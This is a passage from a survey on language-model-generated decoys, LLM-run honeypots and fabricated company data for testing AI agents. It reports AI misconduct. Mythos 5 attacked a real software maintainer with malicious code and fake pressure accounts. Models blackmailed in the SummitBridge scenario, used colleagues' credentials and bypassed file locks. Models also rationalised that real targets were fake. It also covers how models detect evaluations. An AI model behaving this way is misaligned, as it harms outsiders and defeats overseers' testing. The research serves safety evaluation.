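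Honeyquest can't measure how much spotting one trap makes people suspect others, because it showed the traps on separate screens and never told participants whether they had been right. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same believable second decoy, making the first one obviously fake for half of them, and comparing how many in each group open the second.

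## Decoys and simulated systems generated by language models

Most of the generators described so far start from a real document, a template or a database. A language model can work from a short description, and the same model can write a configuration file, a log or an invoice.

### Prompting a model for bait

*Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (Reti, Becker and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of this approach. The researchers asked models for seven kinds of data: honeywords, invoices, configuration files, log files, user databases, lists of the services running on a computer, and robots.txt files. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that search engines should skip, so attackers read it for hints about hidden pages.

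Each prompt had four parts:

1. A role or command, such as "Act as a robots.txt generator".
2. Background information, for example about the website.
3. An instruction for that kind of bait, such as including some paths that would interest an attacker.
4. A rule about the output, such as returning the file without an explanation.

The researchers wrote seven versions of the first part, six of the second and five of the last, for 210 combinations. They tried every combination on ChatGPT and scored each robots.txt file out of 10. Security researchers' impressions counted for up to 5 points, similarity to popular websites' files for up to 3, and format for up to 2. A file could lose all 5 impression points for an implausible path. The paper's example is a pet-food shop with a path to nuclear codes, and ChatGPT apparently made similar mistakes.

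The best prompt scored 8.71 and the worst 2.39, but the ranking near the top means little. Ninety-nine prompts got full marks for impression and format, so only the similarity score separated them. For each of six features, such as the number of blocked paths, that score is

0.5 × (1 − |x − mean| / standard deviation)

where x is the value in the generated file. Popular websites block 76 paths on average, with a standard deviation of 229, so a file that blocks none still gets 0.33 out of 0.5. Over all six features, an empty file would get about 2.1 of the 3 points, more than the best prompt's 1.7. The test can help a defender avoid bad prompts, but it can't show which of the good ones produces the best bait.

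### One prompt, four models

Reti and colleagues then used one of the best combinations to generate all seven kinds of data with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Gemini. GPT-4 and Gemini returned nothing when asked for a database of names, email addresses, passwords and birthdays, probably because their safety rules blocked a request that looked like one for stolen personal data. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 did write databases, but the security researchers who rated the results found neither credible. (According to the paper's text, only GPT-3.5 got the database's syntax right, but the table also gives LLaMA-2 a good mark.) GPT-3.5's configuration files weren't credible either, while those from LLaMA-2 and Gemini were.

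The researchers conclude that the best prompt for one model may not suit another. This is plausible, since models differ in what they refuse and how much unwanted explanation they add. But the researchers chose the wording on ChatGPT and tried only one combination on the other models, so some of the differences may come from the models themselves rather than the prompt. To find out, they would have needed to try several prompts on each model.

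### The same password eighteen times

Reti and colleagues warn that a language model without an outside source of randomness tends to repeat patterns. Newer models still do this when they write passwords. *Vibe Password Generation*, a test of recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models by the security firm Irregular, found that their passwords look strong but are weak. ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn* reports that 50 passwords from Claude included only 30 distinct ones, and one appeared 18 times. Gizmodo reports that nearly all of ChatGPT's passwords began with "v" and most of Gemini's with "K" or "k".

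This is a problem for anyone who plants several generated credentials. If each new password has a 36 percent chance of being the one Claude generates most often, a defender who asks for ten has a 92 percent chance of getting that password at least twice. A thief would find it odd for two unrelated accounts to have the same random-looking 16-character password.

A single password of this kind is weaker evidence of a trap. Irregular also found that AI coding tools put such passwords into real software, often without the developer noticing, so a thief who avoided them all would miss some genuine ones. Generating decoy passwords with an ordinary random number generator avoids the problem, as it does for the phone numbers in fake database rows.

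### Decoys from real attackers

Security analysts also use the word "decoy" for a document that an attacker shows a victim while malicious software starts in the background. *Tracing a Paper Werewolf campaign through AI-generated decoys and Excel XLLs* (Fishbein, 2025) describes one that a spying group used against Russian organizations, an invitation to a concert for senior officers. Fishbein, a researcher at the security firm Intezer, concluded from its flaws that AI had generated it. The double-headed eagle in the official stamp looked like a misshapen bird, the letter Д appeared in place of Л several times, and one formal phrase was unidiomatic. Another document in the campaign imitated a letter from the Ministry of Industry and Trade to major defense companies.

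The mistakes may not have mattered, because the script that opened the invitation also started the malicious software. The victim could judge the document only after the software had started, just as an intruder can judge a honeyfile only after opening it has raised an alarm. The Record says it is unclear how successful the attacks were.

In *The other side of the front* (October 2026), Fishbein argued that recurring AI mistakes can help identify the group even after it changes its software. That may work for a while, but another group using the same image generator could make the same mistakes. Analysts are also more likely to recognize a generated document if it has obvious flaws, so the known cases probably make such documents look worse than they usually are.

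### A computer invented one command at a time

A language model can also imitate a whole computer. Cowrie, a widely used honeypot, imitates a Linux command line with prepared replies and files. In shelLM, which Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2023), in *LLM in the Shell*, built with GPT-3.5, the model makes up the replies as the intruder types. No files exist except in the text of the session, so the program has to keep reminding the model what it has already invented:

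1. The program gives the model a long instruction to behave like a Linux terminal, with examples.
2. The intruder lists the files in a folder, and the model invents one called "clients.txt".
3. The program adds the command and the reply to a history.
4. The intruder opens "clients.txt". The program sends the model the original instruction, the whole history and the new command, so the model can see that the file exists and make up its contents.
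5. The contents join the history, so the intruder should see the same text if he opens the file again.

shelLM saves the history under the intruder's username and network address, so an intruder who creates a file should still find it the next day. But the model can miss details in a long history, especially in the middle. When the history reached the model's limit of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), shelLM deleted it, and the intruder would then have seen what looked like a different computer. Resending the whole history is also expensive. Judging by its cost, one session of about 12,700 tokens required roughly 187,000 tokens of input.

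Twelve security researchers who knew that shelLM was a honeypot judged whether each of its 226 replies looked like real Linux output. They accepted 168, or 74 percent. The paper's headline figure of 90 percent covers only the 184 replies that three Linux experts considered correct, of which the participants accepted 167. The other 42 replies were wrong, and the participants noticed 41 of them. At 42 errors in 226 replies, someone who entered 19 commands, the average in the test, would see three or four errors.

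Some errors were obvious, such as a syntax error in response to `w`, a command that lists who is logged in. Others were contradictions between system files. But participants also flagged 17 correct replies, including a file list they thought was too short, though many small systems have no more files than that.

The survey *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes another early study, in which five graduate students found only 52 percent of GPT-3.5's replies convincing. The model had particular trouble with long and compound commands.

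### Eighty-nine attackers

*VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025) extended shelLM to imitate databases, email servers and websites, and tested a retrained version of shelLM on 89 people in a university security class. Each participant got either shelLM or a real Ubuntu Linux system and tried to steal a secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being detected. They knew that the system might be a honeypot, but not that a language model might be running it.

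| System | Thought it was real | Thought it was a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Real Ubuntu (46 people) | 16 (35%) | 30 (65%) |
| shelLM (43 people) | 13 (30%) | 30 (70%) |

The researchers emphasize that shelLM deceived about 30 percent of the people who used it, but the real computer convinced only 35 percent. The participants were so suspicious that they could hardly tell the two apart (d′, a measure of how well they distinguished them, was about 0.13). With so few participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points in shelLM's favor to 24 in the real system's favor.

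Participants who suspected the real system gave reasons such as tempting file names and a task that was too easy. Some who suspected shelLM had better evidence. One couldn't create an alias (a custom shortcut for a command), and another got only a partial list of running programs. Anyone can repeat these two checks. As in the Columbia traffic test, the group's average is a poor measure of what the best judge can do.

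The researchers also put ten copies of shelLM on the internet for five days in February 2025 and found that it answered 98.9 percent of 276 commands correctly. But nearly all the attackers were automated, and 83 of the commands were file transfers by a program that disconnected immediately afterward. The only person who explored the system got six correct replies out of seven, and the total of 276 appears not to include his commands.

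### Newer models and longer memories

Newer models write better replies than GPT-3.5. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models also keep the invented computer consistent. Each of its 1,032 sessions has three related commands, which request information about a computer's network, then its software and then its hardware. Another model judged the replies, partly by comparing them with the output of a real Linux machine.

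| System | Replies that matched real output in content and form | Sessions without contradictions | Usefulness to an attacker (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 17% | 45% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 15% | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 16% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 11% | 3.24 |

None of the language models kept more than 21 percent of sessions consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at matching network connections to programs (30 percent) and worst on tables that pair network addresses with hardware addresses (1 percent).

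These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers fixed all three commands in advance, so a later command could name a network card that the model had never mentioned. Cowrie received the same commands, but it supports few of them, so it has fewer chances to contradict itself.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack 16 simulated web applications. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to honeypots run by language models and 30.7 to simple ones with fixed rules. They recognized the model-run honeypots about 24 percent of the time, and the simple ones far more often. The model-run honeypots had an easier task than those in *ReconPotBench*, because each model received a full specification of the application and had less to invent.

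When the agents suspected a honeypot, they often pointed to replies that conflicted with earlier requests or with the specification. In one variation, a small model decided whether each request needed the history of earlier exchanges, and the honeypot answered the others without it to save money. One agent's detection rate rose from 38 to 66 percent, and the share of ordinary functional tests that the honeypot passed fell from 97 to 61 percent. Yet that agent sent more requests (110 instead of 83), so a long visit is poor evidence that an attacker believes a system is real.

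### Keeping the facts outside the model

Files written in advance can also contradict each other, even if each one reads well on its own. Suppose a model writes 20 files for an invented company, and each file mentions the same ten facts, such as the finance director's name and the main server's address. If the model gets each fact right 98 percent of the time, the chance that all 200 mentions agree is about 2 percent (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018).

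Real companies' files also contradict each other, but the contradictions usually have a cause. For example, files written before a server moved may give its old address, whereas a language model's mistakes may appear in files of any date.

It is safer to store the facts outside the model and let it write the surrounding text. In *LLMHoney* (2025), ordinary code handles common commands with a virtual file system, and the model answers only unusual ones. A file the intruder creates therefore stays in the file list even if the model would have left it out. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and has a model plan the deception in advance, then freezes the plan. In tests against AI attackers, the fixed plan protected the real service so well that improvising could add little protection.

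Stored facts can also prevent repeated names. Sladić and colleagues had to tell their model several times not to use generic names in its fake database. Even a natural-looking name becomes a clue that a system is fake if an attacker keeps finding it in other honeypots. Asking for originality may not help much, because a new session has no record of the names the model used in the last one. A program can avoid repeats by drawing names from a long list and recording which ones it has used.

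### Checks outside the simulation

An attacker can expose some false claims however well the model writes them. ShelLM can print a convincing report that it has downloaded a file, but it never contacts the other computer. An attacker can ask it to fetch a file from his own server and see whether a request arrives. Bridges and colleagues describe a similar test in Honeypot Hunter, a program documented in 2004 that spammers used to check computers they hoped to send mail through. The program asked the suspect computer to connect back to the spammer's own machine. If the computer reported success but no connection arrived, it was a honeypot.

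The defender could let the honeypot make real connections, but an intruder might then use it to attack someone else. Avoiding that risk is a main reason to simulate the computer.

Slow replies can also reveal a honeypot. The models in the main *Honeyval* tests typically took 3 to 14 seconds to reply, and some agents cited the delays as evidence of a honeypot. In one comparison, a faster model cut the delay from 2.5 seconds to 0.6, but the detection rate rose from 38 to 50 percent, perhaps because the model's replies were less accurate.

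A thief can check generated documents against outside sources, just as they can check honey records. For example, they could search a public company register for an invoice's invented supplier.

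## Fabricated company data in tests of AI agents

People who test AI agents also write fake company files, but for the agents to read. An agent is a language model given a job and tools, such as an email account or a command line. Testers want to know whether it will misuse what it finds while working, such as a colleague's password or an executive's secret.

Developers can look for overeager behavior by agents in records of real use, but outsiders can't see those records, as Lim and Neo (2026) point out in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. An agent that misuses a real password can also do damage. In an invented company, the tester knows who owns every credential and what the agent had permission to do, and can repeat the situation with one detail changed.

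When part of a test's setting is real, an agent can affect people outside the test, as happened in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models with internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

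### An invented firm and a planted secret

A well-known early example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025. *Thought Branches* (2025), a separate paper, reuses one of its scenarios and describes the setup. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm called SummitBridge, and can read and send company email. The emails reveal that the firm plans to shut the assistant down and that the technology chief responsible has a compromising secret. One email reads, "Never send messages like this to my work email!" The scenario tests whether the model uses the secret for blackmail.

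The secret works like a honeytoken, since Alex has no legitimate use for it. But because reading email is Alex's job, only misuse of the secret counts, as with the fake loans in the banking experiment. The emails therefore have to remain believable after the model has read them. The prompt in *Thought Branches* may make them less believable by placing Alex in a "sandboxed" (isolated) email client, which sounds more like a test than an office.

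Anthropic also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 called the situation real with runs in which it called it a test. The model blackmailed far more often when it called the situation real. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is, but the runs were grouped by what the model said, not assigned at random. The model may also have been less likely to question whether the setting was real in runs where it was already leaning toward blackmail.

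A tester can avoid this problem by deciding what to tell the model. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which studies models in simulated crimes, varied whether it told them that a user was carrying out their plans in the real world. The results show that a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated the claim credible, yet its refusal rate rose from 4.5 to 73.2 percent when it was given the strongest version along with a statement about responsibility. DeepSeek-R1 rated the strongest version credible about 95 percent of the time and never refused.

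### Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real

In the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a study of why the model went ahead with the attack. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines whether better information would have stopped it.

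On a long task, the record of a model's work grows too large, so the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the websites' replies, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack was within the exercise and whether it would harm anyone.

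After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. The instruction therefore worked much better than the facts, although with so few runs the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent.

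Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the seven models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

The reruns were simulated, so the claim that the maintainer was real was true of the incident but false of the experiment. A model that saw through the simulation could reasonably have concluded that nobody would get hurt. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. This explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, since it gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers use such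 files too, so the file is no evidence either way:

odds after seeing the file = odds before × Pr(file | simulated) / Pr(file | real)

If the file is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every such argument they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them most often. The judges in the Columbia traffic test also leaned toward "fake" when unsure, but they gained nothing by it, whereas answering "fake" let Mythos 5 finish its task.

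Testers can also cause this mistake. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

A model that suspects the websites and files around it are fake may misbehave in ways it otherwise wouldn't, while one that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual. The two suspicions may therefore bias a test in opposite directions.

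Järviniemi and colleagues found both in a larger evaluation of eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32 percent of runs, but said in 89 percent that its tools' replies were fabricated. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs and raised the possibility of an alignment test (a check of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2 percent. Three later Claude models tried in 1 percent of runs or fewer, but suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Their lower rates may reflect better behavior or only better recognition of the test.

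The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

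Testers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this systematically, testing nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the best score in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

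Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript and used the share of "test" answers as the transcript's rating. They chose a separate set of questions for each model because the most effective questions differed between models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7, far better than people did at telling shelLM from a real computer.

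This is closer to an upper bound, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. The even mix of test and real transcripts also makes the task easier than it would be in real use. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of tests and 10 percent of real sessions as tests. If only one session in a thousand is a test, fewer than 1 percent of the flagged sessions will be tests.

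Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two sets of prompts, but not that the difference affects their behavior.

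The newest system cards also include measures of the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29 percent of test scenarios. The digest suggests that behavior in the other 71 percent is a more reliable signal, but this is true only if the internal measure misses few cases. The 29 percent also isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 80 percent, which was based on what the model wrote rather than on its internal activity.

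### Do AI agents take honeytokens?

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to steal records from a mock online service. A debugging page leaked the real key, and other parts of the service contained bait, including a backup file with a fake key. In two sessions with bait, a small model ignored all of it, took the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests.

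Ghifiardi then removed the leak and put a fake key in its place. A different small model ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions:

| Debugging page | Records stolen | Agent caught using the fake key |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | – |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | – |
| Offers a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The fake key caught nearly every agent but prevented no more thefts than removing the page did. The instructions told the agent where to look and where to use a key, so 19 out of 20 isn't an estimate of how tempting the key was. The experiment does show that bait needs to be on the agent's route, because a thief who has already found a working key has no reason to collect another.

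In a later trial, an agent with a legitimate job also used a planted key. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it fetched the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost access. Another legitimate agent, running on a different model, saw the planted key and did not use it. Because even an agent doing legitimate work may use any key that looks helpful, the use of a planted credential is much weaker evidence of what an agent was trying to do than of what it did.

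Lim and Neo tested three larger models in ordinary programming work. The user asked the agent to submit some code, but the agent's own credential failed, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, and its reasoning in one run included "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts."

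These rates combine two probabilities:

Pr(uses it) = Pr(finds it) × Pr(uses it, if found)

In several runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. If agents had found it in only 30 of 100 runs and used it in 6, the rate of use would be 6 percent overall but 20 percent in the runs where they had the opportunity. The paper doesn't report how many runs revealed the credential, so the low rates can't show how often agents refrain from using one they have found.

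Lim and Neo also show that an agent's behavior depends heavily on whether it knows the rules. In another scenario, three models had to edit a file that turned out to be locked, and they got around the lock, or tried to, in 87 to 94 percent of runs. Because a lock can be a mistake, the researchers repeated the test with a written rule against changing locked files. Two models stopped this behavior completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. Most of the original behavior was therefore a response to an unexplained obstacle, and only those 13 runs are good evidence of defiance. A scenario with a colleague's password needs an equally clear rule.

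### Paired tests with a model as judge

AI testing now uses the Columbia group's paired test almost unchanged. A judge, usually a language model, compares a test transcript with a transcript of real use and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the test transcript, so 50 percent would be ideal.

Many of these tests use Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates both the user and the computer for the model being tested. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code to work with. In tests for cheating on programming tasks, this raised the average realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of cheating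 didn't change significantly, so making a test more realistic doesn't necessarily change its result.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, asked the tested model itself to help. Before each move, their system works like this:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or computer output.
2. A copy of the tested model criticizes each draft, and the auditor revises it. This happens twice.
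3. After each revision, another copy picks whichever version looks more like real use.
4. The four surviving versions compete in a knockout, and the winner goes into the test.

In a separate experiment on programming tasks, the researchers ran the tested model inside the software that programmers normally use with it, such as Claude Code. These are the win rates, with the tested model as judge:

| Model | Ordinary test | With criticism and revision | Ordinary programming test | Inside the usual software |
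|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped every model, but even in the best case Sonnet 4.6 identified the test 74 percent of the time. The criticism may also have taught the auditor to produce what one particular judge accepts as real. That is partly the aim, since the test has to seem real to that model, but a second judge would show whether the improvement is more general.

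The real transcripts in this comparison are about different subjects from the tests, so a judge may recognize a test because it involves a moral dilemma, even if every detail is convincing. Comparing a decoy tax form with a real shopping list has the same weakness. Lim and Neo reduced this problem by including real sessions in which an agent had misbehaved.

They also started each test from a genuine programming session, which their auditor cut at a suitable point and continued toward the planted temptation. The finished tests had a win rate of 42 percent against other real sessions, compared with 43 percent for the original sessions and 29 percent for tests the auditor invented from nothing. The score for the original sessions is a valuable control because it shows how this judge scores genuine sessions. The study of EDGE's fake documents had no such control.

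Still, the judge saw the genuine opening along with the invented continuation, so the opening may have been the main reason the continuation seemed real. The edited recordings in the Columbia traffic test had the same advantage. The comparison also used only ten original sessions. The judge was the same model as the auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and may have been worse at detecting signs of fabrication than the models under test.

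Comparing single replies would be a more demanding test. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that simulates an agent's surroundings, a judge sees the history and the agent's latest action, followed by the real system's result and the simulator's in random order. Both results follow the same history and action, so the topic can't give the answer away. The researchers used this comparison to choose and adjust their judge, but it would also suit fake mailboxes and file systems.

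### Variability across scenarios

Testers need many scenarios, and a program can easily write hundreds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, and Järviniemi and colleagues generated their 100 automatically. But if the same model writes them all, they may share names, phrases or plots, like decoys so similar that a thief can find them all with one search.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a writer's style affects how much a session looks like a test. Six models judged real sessions that had involved different AI models. The model that had taken part explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, though it should have made no difference. All the judges found Claude's sessions the least test-like. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine messages at the end of each session. An auditor's style could plausibly give away a whole set of tests, but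 the experiment didn't measure this directly because the sessions were real.

The Columbia definition of variability suggests a better check. A tester could show a model several transcripts, tell it that they are tests, and see whether it gets better at recognizing the next test. If it does, the scenarios share a clue that they are tests. The tester should also check that the scenarios don't all come from one source. Lim and Neo took at most four sessions from any software project, because a random sample of 100 would have included about 31 from a single project.

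### Certificates, hashes and dates

Models examine technical details. In Lim and Neo's tests, Kimi K3 said a made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". When Mythos 5 checked GitHub's website certificate in one of AISI's simulations, the simulator made up the output. Mythos 5 reasoned that no exercise could have a genuine certificate, and concluded that it was on the real site. In another run, it decided that GitHub was fake despite the certificate.

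The improvement from running models inside their usual software is stronger evidence that such details matter. Doing so changes the instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders around the model, and win rates rose for every model in the table.

The lessons about file dates, folder sizes and working hours are inferences from research on fake file systems. They probably apply to AI agents too, because an agent can list a folder as easily as a thief can, and can check hundreds of dates without tiring. A tester could check this for file dates by giving half of the agents a company whose files all date from the same minute, giving the other half the same company with realistic dates, and comparing how many in each group become suspicious.

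### Bait that is too convenient

An agent may suspect a password for the same reason that Honeyquest's participants suspected "passwords.txt", but real details can look planted too. The maintainer in AISI's incident was a real developer who openly mentioned using AI tools, yet Mythos 5 later wrote that "Real developers rarely broadcast this; exercise designers plant it". Removing every convenient detail would therefore make a test less realistic, and wouldn't stop a model inclined to call its target fake.

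Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism also changes the kind of misbehavior a test brings out. Their more realistic tests were longer and more gradual, and the wrongdoing in them was less obvious. In the original tests, much of GPT-5.5's worst behavior was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when wrongdoing was documented, it was bluntly ordered to drop the matter, and it had nobody else to turn to. The realistic tests didn't combine these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic tests because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work.

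The SummitBridge emails also put a threat and the means of blackmail in the same inbox. A result from that scenario shows what a model can do when it finds both, but not how often both would occur together in a real office.

### When nobody takes the bait

If no intruder opens a honeyfile, the defender may move it or give it a more enticing name. A tester who makes such changes because an AI agent ignored a colleague's password biases the test toward finding misbehavior, since leaving the password alone is a valid result.

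Suppose a model misuses a planted password 5 percent of the time, however the tester words the scenario. The tester tries 20 versions with 20 runs each and keeps the one with the most misuse. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one version will show a rate of 15 percent or more by luck alone. Running the chosen version again on fresh samples would correct this error, but a scenario chosen because it produces misuse may still be very unlike ordinary work.

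Ahlqvist and colleagues found evidence of the second problem. They let the auditor try several approaches within each test and picked the one that produced the most worrying behavior. On average, the resulting tests were much less realistic than the tests improved by criticism. Searching for the worst case is still useful for finding out whether a model can ever behave badly. To estimate how often it does, the tester should choose scenarios for their realism before seeing what the model does, and report how many agents found the bait, how many suspected it and how many misused it.

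### Thousands of runs

Ben Salem could use each student only once, because a student who had heard about the decoys could no longer play an unsuspecting thief. A tester can run an AI agent thousands of times, and it won't remember earlier runs unless someone gives it a memory, so even rare behavior can be measured. If an agent steals a password in one of every 1,000 runs on average, a tester has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once in 3,000 runs (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

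Running one scenario 3,000 times provides evidence only about that scenario. If the fake company contains an obvious clue that it is fake, the agent can notice it in every run. In Lim and Neo's tests, 92 percent of the variation in realism came from differences between the original sessions, and almost none came from the tested model or the kind of temptation. They would therefore learn more about realism by adding new sessions than by repeating the old ones.

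### Models that have read about the tests

The SummitBridge scenario is public, and *Thought Branches* prints its prompts. A model trained on the web since 2025 may have had them in its training data, along with articles explaining what the test is for. Few intruders have studied the exact system they are about to enter. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognized an alignment test and identified its precise purpose. This doesn't prove that the model had seen descriptions of the test in training, since the purpose may have been obvious from the scenario.

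There is better evidence that information about fakes can help an AI recognize them. The Rouxii attackers recognized far more honeypots once their instructions explained the telltale signs. Those signs were in the prompt, however, so the result doesn't show that something a model read in training would help as much. A tester could check by running the published SummitBridge scenario alongside a version with the same plot but new names, wording and business. If models recognized the published version as fake more often, they would probably be remembering it from training, and the tester would know to stop using it.
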